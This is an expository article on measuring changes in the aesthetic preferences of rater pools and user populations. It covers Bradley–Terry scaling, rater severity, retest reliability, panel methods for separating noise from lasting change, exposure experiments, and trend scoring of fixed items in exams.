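# Measuring drift in the aesthetic preferences of rater pools and user populations

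## What does it mean for the taste of a group of judges to change?

Aesthetic preference drift is a change over months or years in the images, texts, songs or other works that a group of people likes best. To measure it, researchers borrow from empirical aesthetics (the experimental study of liking and beauty), educational testing (where examiners can become harsher or more lenient as they mark), survey research and machine learning. Drift matters in practice because companies that build image generators and chatbots use people's votes to decide which system is better, and often train new systems on such votes.

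A rater pool is the group of people, such as paid annotators or visitors to a voting site, whose ratings or votes are collected for a particular purpose in a given period. A user population is everyone who uses a product or medium. Researchers infer its taste from people's choices as well as their ratings.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen work for Rapidata, a company that gathers votes through mobile apps. Their paper, *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), reports that 144,292 people in 145 countries cast more than two million votes in a few days on pairs of pictures from four image generators. One of the three questions was "Which image do you prefer?" The style ranking, based only on the answers to that question, put Flux.1 first and Stable Diffusion last. If Rapidata showed the same 4,512 pictures to a pool in 2030 and got a different order, the pictures could not be the reason.

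### Why nobody can look up the right answer

An annotator who labels facts can be provably wrong. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) allows that the true value behind a label may be unknown or contested, and that a single true value may not exist. Even so, we don't need to know a tree's species to know that tagging a photograph of it as a strawberry is wrong. When a judge votes for the glossier of two illustrations, there is no comparable fact to check the vote against.

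*Post-response βγ power predicts the degree of choice-based learning* reports an experiment in which participants saw pairs of occupations and answered which they would rather do and which pays more. The experimenters could check the salary answers against a Japanese ministry's statistics, but they could compare the preference answers only with the participants' own earlier ratings of the same occupations. Judgments of taste can usually be compared only with other judgments, which may also have changed.

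Whether an aesthetic judgment can be correct is an open dispute. Participants in Andow (2022) seemed to think it can, though perhaps only relative to very specific circumstances, while earlier results suggested that people in many cultures mostly reject the idea. The dispute matters less for measurement than one might expect, because even if some aesthetic judgments are correct, there are no known true values against which to grade the raters.

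*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) lists aesthetic judgment and stylistic preference among the domains where correctness depends on a population of evaluators. It proposes that such domains become measurable again once somebody specifies the evaluators, for instance through preference data. The specification also needs a date, because the same evaluators may judge differently a year later.

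The same difficulty affects systems trained on votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training on preferences, developers fit a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs people would choose, and then adjust the generator to produce outputs that score higher. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, observe that the standard methods assume fixed preferences. When preferences change, old votes contradict new ones, and these methods treat the contradiction as labelling error. Son, Bankes and colleagues instead give older votes less weight. At a discount of 0.9 per period, a vote nine periods older than the latest votes counts about 0.39 as much as they do. They tested this on simulated drift, created for example by switching between the reward models that labelled the data, so their experiments do not show how fast human taste changes.

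Discounting older votes also favors the newest ones regardless of why they differ. Son and colleagues list new information, cultural trends and a changed demographic mix of the people asked among the possible causes of a shift. A developer might want to follow a cultural trend but not a change in who happened to be recruited, and the discount treats both the same way.

### Preferences, ratings and votes

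A preference is how much a person likes one item relative to others. A rating is the number or label that the person reports. It may express an absolute judgment, in which the person judges an item against a standard they have in mind, for example by giving it five out of seven. "Both are bad" is also an absolute judgment, even though the rater sees two items. A comparative judgment is a choice between items seen together.

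Analysts usually turn comparative judgments into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that item i beats item k at p_i / (p_i + p_k). Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen estimated strengths of 29.86 for Flux.1 and 21.99 for Stable Diffusion on the preference question, so the model predicts that a Flux.1 picture beats a Stable Diffusion picture about 58% of the time. The basic model assumes that the process behind the votes does not change, so each item has one strength for the whole period. Son and colleagues drop this assumption by letting strength depend on time.

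### A model of one rating

Suppose that person j rates item i at time t. A simple account of the rating y is:

y = a(j,t) + b(j,t) · u(j,t,i) + noise

Here u is the preference, meaning how much the person likes that item at that time. The factor b describes how widely the person spreads ratings across the scale, so a low b means the ratings are crowded together. The term a is severity, and a low a means strict marking. Noise covers slips, moods and inattention.

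If a rater's u is −1, 0 and 1 for a plain, a mixed and a glossy illustration, with a at 4 and b at 1, the ratings are 3, 4 and 5, ignoring noise. If the rater becomes stricter and a falls to 3, the ratings become 2, 3 and 4, in the same order. If b doubles instead, they spread out to 2, 4 and 6, again in the same order. If only u changes, and it reverses completely because the rater has come to prefer the plain style, the ratings are 5, 4 and 3. The mean is still 4, so tracking only the mean would miss this reversal of taste, although it would show a one-point drop when the rater became stricter without changing the ranking.

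The severity term comes from educational testing. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) models examiners who mark over hours or days. Each examiner has a severity at each time point that depends on the severity at the previous one, and other parameters for how they use the steps of the scale. (Uto's severity lowers the mark, so it corresponds to −a.) Simpler models in the same family hold an examiner's severity constant, an assumption that *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* calls "too stringent" because severity is likely to fluctuate. These exam models transfer imperfectly to aesthetics because they assume that each examinee has one underlying ability, which different examiners mark more or less strictly. In the rating model above, u depends on both the person and the item, so a departure from the consensus that looks like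 error in an exam may reflect a person's taste.

Ratings alone cannot determine a and u separately. If a person comes to like every illustration a little less, the scores fall exactly as they would if the person had started to mark more strictly. Analysts separate the two by convention, for example by fixing the average of u over a constant set of items at zero, which assigns every uniform rise or fall in scores to a.

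Writers therefore differ on whether a threshold shift, a change in how good an item must be before people call it acceptable, counts as a change of taste. The same doubt arises over differences between people at one moment. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) call the interpretation of such differences "controversial" in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*. In their example, three items have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and one rater gives them 1, 2 and 3. This rater may agree with the others but use the scale differently, or may actually like all three items less.

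Whether a rater's overall level of rating counts as taste affects published figures. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had people rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces twice, a week apart, and calculated how much of their taste was private, meaning stable within a person but different between people. For participants who rated by their own taste, the private share was 0.74 for artworks and 0.36 for faces when the calculation ignored overall level, and 0.79 and 0.44 when it counted level as taste.

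Health researchers call the problem response shift, a change in what a patient's answers mean. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, a paper on happiness surveys, describes a person who rated a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then had a kidney stone, and afterwards rated the unchanged pain at 5. This is called recalibration. An influential scheme from 1999 makes it a type of response shift, while *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* treats it as one possible cause. The 1999 scheme also includes reprioritization, which *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* defines as a change in the importance of the parts of the thing rated. An aesthetic parallel would be a rater who starts to care more about finish than about composition, which is a change in u in the model.

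Taste drift is a lasting change in u, and so in which items people prefer, that neither random variation nor a change in who answers can explain. A threshold shift can happen while the ranking of items stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model a voter who compares two chatbot answers and rejects both when the better one falls below the threshold. They add that a voter who reads more closely and notices more flaws will also reject more, even with the same threshold, so a rise in rejections does not by itself prove that the threshold has moved.

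### What can move a pool's average

Reports on a rater pool usually give one figure for everyone. To see what lies inside it, divide the raters into groups g, by age, country or date of arrival. The pool's average at time t is then a weighted sum:

M(t) = Σ w_g(t) · m_g(t)

The weight w_g is the share of all ratings that come from group g, and m_g is the average rating within the group, or the share of its votes that go to a given option. The weights add up to one. Because they are based on the number of ratings rather than the number of people, a few busy raters can have a large influence.

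A composition change is a movement in M that arises because different people are in the pool. It can occur even if no individual's taste changes. Rapidata's pool, for example, had too many raters from Africa and slightly too few from Asia relative to the world's population, and Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen mention that they could adjust this in future. The adjustment would make the pool more representative, but it would also change the weights between one round and the next, and a reader comparing the two rankings would have to allow for that.

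Five things can move the average:

1. Noise. A second batch of votes from the same people will give a slightly different figure, and careless raters add to the uncertainty. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a taxonomy of disagreement that keeps sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information apart from differences that are genuinely subjective.
2. Severity or scale use (a and b).
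3. Preference (u).
4. Membership, which acts through the weights. People may join or leave, or the same people may vote more or less often than before.
5. The items or their context. The collector may have replaced some items. Or the items are the same and something around them is different, such as the other pictures in the session, the wording of the question or the screen.

Of the five changes, only a change in preference is taste drift. Several of them can happen together, and a change of context may affect ratings by making raters stricter.

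### Glossy against plain

Suppose a rater pool chooses a glossy illustration over a plain one 59% of the time in year one and 70% in year two. The raters see the same pairs of illustrations both years and must pick one from each pair. In Bradley–Terry terms, the strength of the glossy style rises from 1.4 to 2.3 times that of the plain style.

Severity drops out at once. A rater picks the glossy picture when its y is the higher of the two, and since a is the same for both pictures it cancels. However strict the pool has become, strictness cannot produce these eleven points. Nobody fills in a scale either, so b has no separate role. (With a button for rejecting both pictures this would no longer be safe, because stricter raters would remove some pairs from the count, and perhaps not a random selection of them.)

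Whether chance could explain the rise from 59% to 70% depends on the number of votes. Rapidata collected 26 votes on each comparison. With 26 votes in each year, the difference has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the rise is very weak evidence of a real change. With 2,000 independent votes in each year, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and chance alone is not a plausible explanation. Real votes are seldom fully independent, since one person casts several, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

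A less obvious possibility is that raters became less careless. Random clicks move any such percentage towards 50. If attentive raters favoured gloss 70% of the time in both years, and 55% of votes were random in the first year but none were in the second, the results would be exactly these two figures. Carelessness on that scale seems unlikely in a pool that screens its raters, but a smaller improvement in attention could account for part of the rise.

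The same people may also have come to like gloss more, although two readings a year apart could not show whether the change will last. The pool in year two may instead contain more people who liked gloss all along; the two percentages do not show how much each group of raters contributed to them. Raters in year two may also have seen the same pairs among different pictures, or on better screens. Any of these could explain the rise, alone or in combination, and the two percentages do not favour one over another.

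## How much do the same people's preferences change over time?

A panel is a study that asks the same people the same questions in several rounds, or waves. If the same people judge the same pairs of pictures in both years, new members cannot explain a rise in votes for the glossy style. The rise could still be noise, because people who judge a picture twice often give two different answers, even over a gap so short that nobody would expect their taste to have changed.

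The usual measure of this is retest reliability. It is the correlation between two ratings of the same items by the same person when there is no reason to expect a real change. A reliability of 1 means the second set of ratings has exactly the same pattern as the first, and 0 means the two sets are unrelated. The time between ratings has to be short enough that taste doesn't change and long enough that people forget their answers, but no gap is certain to meet both conditions.

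### Ranking the same pictures two weeks apart

*How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (Pugach, Leder and Graham, 2017) studied 76 people aged 3 to 99. Each person ranked the eight printed pictures in each of four sets from least to most favourite: landscape paintings, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same sitters. Everyone ranked the pictures again two weeks later, without knowing beforehand that the second session would repeat the task.

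The researchers scored each person's stability by averaging how many places the pictures had moved and subtracting that average from 4. Identical rankings score 4, and an exact reversal scores 0 because the pictures then move four places on average. Pairs of random rankings score 1.37 on average.

| Group | People | Stability index | Average places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 3–6 | 13 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
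| Aged 7–9 | 9 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Aged 11–16 | 11 | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| Undergraduates | 16 | 2.93 | 1.07 |
| Adults of 30 and over | 12 | 2.79 | 1.21 |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 15 | 2.31 | 1.69 |

Every group repeated its earlier rankings better than chance, but none came close to repeating them exactly. If random ranking counts as 0% and perfect repetition as 100%, the undergraduates reached 59%, the older adults 36% and the youngest children 22%. These results do not support the popular idea that old people are set in their ways. But the groups were small, and the older adults lived in Vienna while everyone else lived in the United States. The study also compared separate groups of people at each age, so it cannot show that anyone becomes less consistent as they grow old.

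Conscious memory of an earlier ranking is probably not the main reason people repeat it. Before the second ranking, participants were asked to pick out the pictures they had seen before. The youngest and oldest groups were right about 76% of the time and the other groups 94% to 97%, and differences in memory accounted for about 24% of the variation in stability. But Pugach and colleagues also cite experiments in which people with Alzheimer's disease ranked most kinds of picture about as consistently as healthy people of the same age, despite much poorer memory for the images.

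The study also found that replacing pictures with close equivalents changed people's rankings more than a two-week gap did. Within a single session, people's rankings of the landscape paintings matched their rankings of photographs of the same places with an index of only 1.99. For portraits the index was 1.57, barely above chance. Rankings of the same pictures two weeks apart scored between 2.47 and 2.65. A panel therefore needs to show exactly the same pictures in every wave.

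Pugach and colleagues also calculated an ordinary rank correlation between the two sessions, which averaged only 0.27. That is hard to reconcile with their main index, which averaged 2.56 overall. This means pictures moved an average of 1.44 places, and movements of that size usually go with a correlation of around 0.6. The index is probably more reliable, since the researchers call it the exact measure and the correlation an approximation.

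They conclude that the reliability of preferences "falls off rapidly over the scale of days". The earlier studies they review don't clearly support this. Hönekopp found a reliability of 0.74 for students' ratings of facial attractiveness over one week. McManus and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 for geometric shapes over roughly five months, though with only nine adults. An older study by McManus found fairly strong consistency in four people's preferences among rectangles over about two years, though he gave the test somewhat differently the second time. Faces and rectangles are not really comparable, and four people is a very small sample. Still, the figures look more like a roughly constant amount of noise, present from the first retest, than a steady decline.

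### How noise limits claims about drift

Suppose that 200 people rate one picture on a seven-point scale and rate it again a year later. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 in each wave, and the reliability r is 0.7. If nobody's taste changes, the standard deviation of the individual change scores is

1.5 × √(2(1 − r)) = 1.5 × √0.6 ≈ 1.16

If the change scores roughly follow a normal distribution, about 39% of the raters will move by more than a point through noise alone, so a rater who drops from 5 to 4 has given almost no evidence of a change of taste. The average is far steadier. Its standard error is 1.16/√200, or about 0.08, so a shift of 0.2 in the mean would stand out. A panel of this size can detect that its members have changed on average and still be unable to tell which of them changed. (Two separate samples of 200 people would have a standard error of 0.15, so for this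 purpose a panel makes much better use of its raters.)

Noise also makes a group chosen for its high scores appear to change, an effect called regression to the mean. With a reliability of 0.7, raters who scored a glossy picture two points above the average in the first wave will score it about 1.4 points above the average in the second, even if no one's taste has changed. A report on these raters alone would appear to show them losing interest in gloss.

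Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues (2020), in *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity*, give an example from aesthetics of how much one person's preferences must change for the change to be meaningful. They measured how strongly 91 people's liking for simple designs depended on symmetry, complexity, balance and curved contours, and gave each person a slope for each feature. Someone with a high slope for symmetry likes symmetrical designs much more than asymmetrical ones, and someone with a slope near zero likes both about equally. If someone starts rating every design lower by the same amount, their slopes stay the same.

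For symmetry, the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.82 across people. On retest, one person's slope had to change by 1.47 to count as more than measurement error. That is nearly twice the standard deviation, so only very large changes in an individual's preference would be detectable.

Averaging across people doesn't remove every error, however. The group's average slope for symmetry rose by 0.24 between test and retest and its slope for complexity fell by 0.29, and chance does not easily explain either shift. Corradi and colleagues attribute both to a handful of participants. They also suspect that the test, which they had shortened to between 20 and 24 designs per feature, was too short. Whatever the cause, a panel with only these two waves would have seemed to show people coming to like symmetry more and complexity less. The standard error of a mean accounts for errors that differ from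 person to person, but not for an effect that retaking the test has on many people at once.

### Using a third wave to separate noise from change

Two waves of ratings are not enough to separate noise from change. If ratings a year apart correlate at 0.6, the raters may have stable tastes but report them inconsistently, or they may report their tastes accurately but have changed them. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate the two using a third wave. It relies on noise lowering the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, however far apart they are, while lasting change lowers it more as the gap grows.

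Call the reliability R, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real preferences. Call the correlation between people's real preferences in waves 1 and 2 s12, and between waves 2 and 3 s23. The observed correlations are then

r12 = R · s12

r23 = R · s23

r13 = R · s12 · s23

Multiplying r12 by r23 and dividing by r13 leaves R alone:

reliability = r12 · r23 / r13

The stability of real preferences from wave 1 to wave 3 is r13 divided by R, which works out as

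stability = r13² / (r12 · r23)

If the observed correlations are 0.60 between waves 1 and 2, 0.60 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.50 between waves 1 and 3, the ratings are fairly reliable, with a reliability of 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. The stability, which is the correlation between people's real preferences in waves 1 and 3, is 0.25/0.36 ≈ 0.69. If all three correlations were 0.60, the reliability would be 0.60 and the stability exactly 1, so all the observed change would be noise.

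These results assume that reliability is the same in every wave, that the noise in one wave is unrelated to the noise in the others and to people's real preferences, and that wave 1 influences wave 3 only through wave 2. The last assumption rules out people who try a new taste and then go back to the old one.

Memory can violate the assumption about noise. Even if nobody's taste changed and ratings would otherwise correlate at 0.50 over any gap, people who half-remember their last answers could raise the correlations between neighbouring waves to 0.60 and leave the one between waves 1 and 3 at 0.50. The formulas would again give a stability of 0.69, instead of the true value of 1. The estimate is also sensitive to sampling error. If the correlation between waves 1 and 3 were 0.55 instead of 0.50, the stability would be 0.84, and with 200 people that difference of 0.05 is only about one standard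 error.

Because the method uses only correlations, it cannot detect a change that everyone shares. If every rater's score for glossy pictures rises by one point, the people who liked them most still like them most, and the stability is still 1. Detecting drift in a whole pool requires examining the averages as well.

### Do people return to where they were?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, object that Heise's model assumes the kind of change they wanted to test for. They compare two explanations for why someone answers a question differently from last time.

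Take a person who rates a picture 6 in the first wave and 4 in the second. On the active updating account, the person has moved to a new position, and the best guess for wave 3 is 4. On the settled dispositions account, the person has a fixed tendency and both answers are temporary departures from it, so the best guess is the average, 5. Kiley and Vaisey put both into one equation for the answer y in wave 3:

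E(y3) = α + φβ · y2 + (1 − φ)β · y1

Here β measures how well a person's answers from the previous two waves predict the new one, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the more recent answer. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, as the settled account predicts. As φ rises towards 1, the prediction depends more on the answer from the previous wave, which is a sign that some changes last.

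Kiley and Vaisey used data from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, which interviewed three panels between 2006 and 2014, each three times over four years. They tested 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. For 75 of them, about 40%, the preferred model had φ fixed at 0.5, so there was no evidence of updating. Most of the 183 estimates of φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6.

Lasting change was small even on a question that showed more evidence of updating than most, which asked whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered in all three waves, 257 changed their answer between the first and the second. If these changes were all temporary departures or errors, about half of the 257, or about 129 people, should have kept the new answer in wave 3, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people is less than 1% of the sample.

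Lasting change did occur on some subjects. All six questions about gay rights showed updating, at a time when Democratic Party leaders came out in favour of gay marriage. On several questions, including general political views, only people aged 30 or under showed evidence of updating. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. In the panel where the president changed between the first two waves, φ was 0.95, while in a panel that fell entirely within the Obama administration it was 0.57. The wording was the same each time, but people were judging a different government. The same could happen with a question such as "How much do you like AI-generated art?", since the art changes from year to year. A panel that rates the same files each time avoids this problem.

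A value of φ near 0.5 doesn't prove that people's preferences are fixed, because measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5. For example, the earlier correlations of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50 fit a group whose preferences change permanently and whose ratings have a reliability of 0.72. Putting those correlations into Kiley and Vaisey's equation gives a φ of about 0.68 instead of 1. Aesthetic ratings are often no more reliable than that, so the test could easily miss modest amounts of real change. As with Heise's method, it also misses a shift that everybody shares, which changes α but not φ.

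In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted models to the answers from all three waves instead of predicting only the last. They analysed each panel separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71% of these and an updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Unlike the earlier method, this one estimates whether the average moves between waves. A strict model with no updating and no movement in the average still fitted acceptably in 83% of the combinations. Neither method can estimate what proportion of people changed.

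These results do not settle the matter for aesthetic taste either. Kiley and Vaisey list musical styles and baby names among the topics their data do not cover. The closest items in the data are habits, such as reading a newspaper and going to a bar. In the 2021 analysis, those two and having a gun at home were the only measures that favoured updating in every panel.

Lawendowski, in *Temporal Stability Of Music Preferences As An Indicator Of Their Underlying Conditionings*, reasons that musical preferences should also be fairly stable if they express personality. But *The instability of omnivorous cultural taste over time* found that Americans' musical taste was broad in 1992 and narrower in 2002 and 2008, and that the replacement of older generations by younger ones did not explain the fall. If the fall was real, many adults must have narrowed their tastes, but changes in the survey's methods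 may have produced it. The surveys also questioned different people each time, so nobody can check whether particular individuals changed.

The length of the panel also matters. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts findings from short panels that lasting change is rare with evidence from long-running panels that people change after major life transitions. It analyzes six long-running panels and allows for both early imprinting and later change. In *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture* (2021), Silber, Struminskaya and colleagues applied Kiley and Vaisey's approach to waves only three months apart. They list the short gap as a limitation because change is less likely within it.

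Vaisey and Kiley recommend starting from the assumption that a changed survey answer is temporary. This seems reasonable for picture ratings too, but the assumption is weaker for a new style, such as AI-generated pictures, than for an old one. Attitudes to abortion or gender may well settle before adulthood, whereas most of today's adults had never seen AI-generated pictures when they were young and may still be forming a view of them.

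### How a panel can change its own results

Taking part in a panel may change what people like. The best-known mechanism is mere exposure, in which people like something more just because they have encountered it before. The psychologist Robert Zajonc made the idea famous in the 1960s. If the effect worked reliably on pictures, every panel that re-rated the same ones would come to like them more.

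The evidence on how much people's preferences change is mixed. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, reviewed by Pugach and colleagues, young adults came to prefer familiar faces but unfamiliar natural scenes. A week later, both preferences had disappeared. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, Smith (2025) showed people pictures briefly and repeatedly. Repetition did not increase how much they liked the pictures or how moved they felt, and three repetitions lowered the ratings of feeling moved. In another of Smith's experiments, repeated viewing made people more likely to mistake AI-generated art for human work, but this effect did not replicate in a large sample.

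Mere exposure is probably a minor concern for a panel whose members see each picture once a year. It could matter more for raters who judge similar pictures every day, since they never go a week without seeing such pictures.

Answering questions can also change people in ways unrelated to familiarity, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Kiley and Vaisey describe two forms that would have opposite effects on their test. Being asked may prompt people to make up their minds, so that they change after the first wave and then stay put, which looks like active updating. Or people may repeat an old answer they no longer believe because they want to appear consistent, which hides real change. Both could occur in an aesthetic panel. A rater asked about composition for the first time may start to notice it, while another may remember giving a painting 6 out of 7 and feel bound to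 repeat that score.

Dropout can also make tastes appear to change. Suppose that 200 people give glossy pictures an average of 4.0, and that the 60 who like them least, with an average of 3.0, find the task tedious and leave. The other 140 averaged 4.43 from the start. If the analyst compares everyone in the first wave with everyone in the second, liking seems to have risen by 0.43 although no one has changed. Comparing the 140 only with their own earlier ratings removes this error, but it can still miss real change if the people who left were those whose taste was changing, for example because they had grown sick of gloss. Vaisey and Kiley weighted the answers in their own data to allow for people who stopped responding, but they acknowledge that their analysis will underestimate lasting change if some unmeasured trait makes people more likely both to drop out and to change.

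Three additions to the design help measure these distortions. A refreshment sample is a group of new people, recruited in the same way as the original panel, who join in a later wave. A rotating panel adds such a group at regular intervals. In 2010, for instance, the General Social Survey had one group answering for the third time, one for the second and one for the first, so analysts could compare newcomers with experienced respondents in the same year. Researchers can also withhold some pictures from a randomly chosen part of the panel. These members have the same general experience of being in the panel as everyone else, but they have never rated those pictures.

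In an invented example, a random half of a panel rates a set of glossy pictures in two successive years. The other half first sees and rates the pictures in year two.

| Who rated the pictures | Year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All members shown them at the start | One | 4.0 |
| Those of them who stayed in the panel | One | 4.3 |
| Those same people | Two | 4.6 |
| Members who stayed but had not seen them before | Two | 4.4 |
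| New recruits | Two | 4.1 |

The panel's average rose from 4.0 to 4.6. Dropout accounts for 0.3 of this rise, because the people who stayed already averaged 4.3 in year one. Having rated the pictures before accounts for another 0.2, the difference between 4.6 and 4.4. The remaining 0.1 may be a change in liking, and the new recruits averaged 4.1, which is also 0.1 above the original panel's starting average.

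Estimating these components takes far more people than estimating a change in the panel's average. The figures of 4.6 and 4.4 come from different people, so with 200 people in each group, the difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,800 people per group. The last 0.1 could still be a change in leniency, because asking the same people again doesn't separate how leniently they rate from how much they like what they're rating.

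### What experiments on exposure can add

Even a perfect panel can show only that people's preferences changed, not why. If its members come to prefer glossy pictures during a year in which they see thousands of them online, the cause may be those pictures, a fashion in advertising, or a new phone with a brighter screen. An exposure experiment can identify a cause because the researcher randomly assigns what each person sees.

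Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, ran such an experiment online with 470 people in the United States. They told 157 participants that the picture they were about to see was made by an AI, and 159 that it was by a human artist with an invented name and biography. Each of these participants then saw one picture from the same set of three, all generated with Midjourney. A control group of 154 saw no picture.

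People who believed an AI had made the picture appreciated it less. Their average was 4.32 on a seven-point scale, against 4.93 for those who believed a human had made it, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. The labels were assigned at random, so the label caused the difference. The AI label had no significant effect on the other measures, such as whether people accepted AI as an artist or felt threatened by it.

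The label effect, a gap of 0.61 points, is about three times the 0.2-point shift that a panel of 200 could detect. If raters in an early wave think some pictures were made by people but have learned to recognise them as AI-generated by a later wave, their ratings could fall without any change in how much they like that kind of image. Researchers can guard against this by asking raters in each wave who or what they think made each picture.

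The experiment does not show whether seeing AI-generated pictures changes what people like afterwards, because participants rated only the picture in front of them, once. Malecki and colleagues think a single exposure is unlikely to change people's minds about the mental capacities of AI, and that repeated exposure or more time may be needed. The same may hold for taste, though they did not test it.

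A test of whether a picture feed changes people's taste would have to last for weeks. Researchers could randomly assign 400 people to see either glossy or plain pictures every day for a month. Both feeds would depict the same subjects, with no mention of the pictures' origin. Before and after the month, everyone would rate a set of pictures that weren't in either feed. If the glossy group's preferences moved further towards gloss than the plain group's, the feed would be the cause, because practice and boredom with the rating task should affect both groups alike.

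With the earlier figures and one rating per person in each wave, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a standard error of about 0.12, so an effect much below a quarter of a point would be hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers would also need to repeat the ratings some weeks after the feeds stopped, because the preferences in Park's experiment disappeared within a week, and an effect that fades so quickly would not count as taste drift.

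## How does re-rating fixed items reveal drift?

Exam bodies often need to compare examiners from different years, even though many of the people have changed. They do this by having the current examiners re-score old answers, a method called trend scoring. The method was designed for educational testing, but the same reasoning applies to judgments of taste. If an essay or a picture has not changed but its score has, the cause must be the raters or the conditions in which they rated it.

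Suppose students averaged 3.1 points on an essay question in one year and 2.9 when the exam body used it again. The second group may have written worse essays, or the examiners may have become stricter. If the current examiners score the first year's essays 0.2 points lower than the original examiners did, the stricter scoring alone could explain the drop.

The procedure usually runs as follows:

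1. The exam body draws a sample of answers from the first year and hides their scores.
2. It mixes them, unmarked, with the new answers.
3. The current examiners score everything with the same rubric, the written rules for awarding points.
4. Analysts compare each old answer's two scores.
5. If the scoring has shifted, the exam body can retrain the examiners and have them score the work again. Analysts can also treat the question as two different questions, one for each year, or drop it from the second year's results.

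### How the comparison can go wrong

The fourth step is harder than it looks. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the American testing organisation ETS, gives an example that amounts to examiners awarding 1 or 2 points by tossing a coin. They do this in both years, so nothing has drifted, and the second score doesn't depend on the first. An analyst then draws 100 old papers for re-scoring and chooses how many have a first score of 1 and how many have a first score of 2.

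| Papers drawn | First score | Re-scored as 1 | Re-scored as 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| | 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 and 90 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| | 2 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| 80 and 20 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

(The published table has the two axis labels the other way round. This is apparently a slip, since the argument only works if the first scores are the ones the analyst fixed.)

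The usual check is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference between the two scores by its standard error. A t above about 2 or below about -2 normally counts as evidence of a real difference.

| Papers drawn | Average first score | Average re-score | Difference | t | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | No drift |
| 10 and 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 6.83 | Examiners are stricter |
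| 80 and 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −4.66 | Examiners are more lenient |

In the sample of 10 and 90, 45 papers lost a point and 5 gained one, because the analyst had chosen far more papers that could lose a point than could gain one. Drawing more papers makes the problem worse, and with 1,000 papers in the same proportions, t would be about 21.7.

This is regression to the mean. In the coin-tossing example a high first score is pure luck, so the fall is as large as possible. A sample with the same mix of scores as the original exam avoids the problem because the falls from the top and the rises from the bottom cancel out. But exam bodies have good reason to draw extra papers from rare score levels, because they need enough of them to check whether examiners are applying that part of the rubric properly. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, draws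 part of its sample in equal numbers from each score level and the rest in proportion to how common each level is.

This problem is probably worse for pictures than for essays. Leder and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of taste in abstract art is individual and about a quarter (0.26) is shared. If a person's own repeated ratings correlate at 0.7, two different people's ratings of the same picture will correlate at only about 0.26 × 0.7, or 0.18. On a seven-point scale with an average of 4, the pictures that one rater scored 6 would then average about 4.4 from a second rater. An analyst who had new raters score only those pictures would see a fall of about 1.6 points even if taste had not changed.

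Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that percentages of agreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose examiners agree on 90% of papers with a first score of 1 but only 60% of papers with a first score of 2. If four papers in five normally score 1, overall agreement is 84%. In a sample with equal numbers of each, it is 75%, and an analyst might mistake the difference for a decline in standards. Reweighting the sample to match the original mix of scores corrects the expected value, but Donoghue and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

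### Comparing re-scores with second scores from the original year

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy uses second scores from the original year, when exam bodies often have two examiners score some of the papers independently. Among papers with the same first score, the analyst compares the current re-scores of some with the original second scores of others. Regression to the mean affects both sets equally, so any remaining difference must have another cause.

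Suppose we take the pictures that one rater scored 6. A second rater in the same year gave them an average of 4.4, and current raters give them an average of 4.1. The right estimate of the change is 4.1 − 4.4 = −0.3. Comparing 4.1 with the original 6 would give −1.9.

This produces one comparison for each level of the first score. To combine them, call the difference at level k Δ_k, its standard error s_k, and the share of original papers at that level w_k. The version that performed best was

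E = Σ w_k Δ_k / √(Σ w_k² s_k²)

When there is no drift, E approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±1.96 suggests drift. Differences in opposite directions can cancel in this sum. If current raters mark the best pictures lower and the worst ones higher, E may be close to zero even though they use the scale differently. Squaring each level's t-value before summing prevents this.

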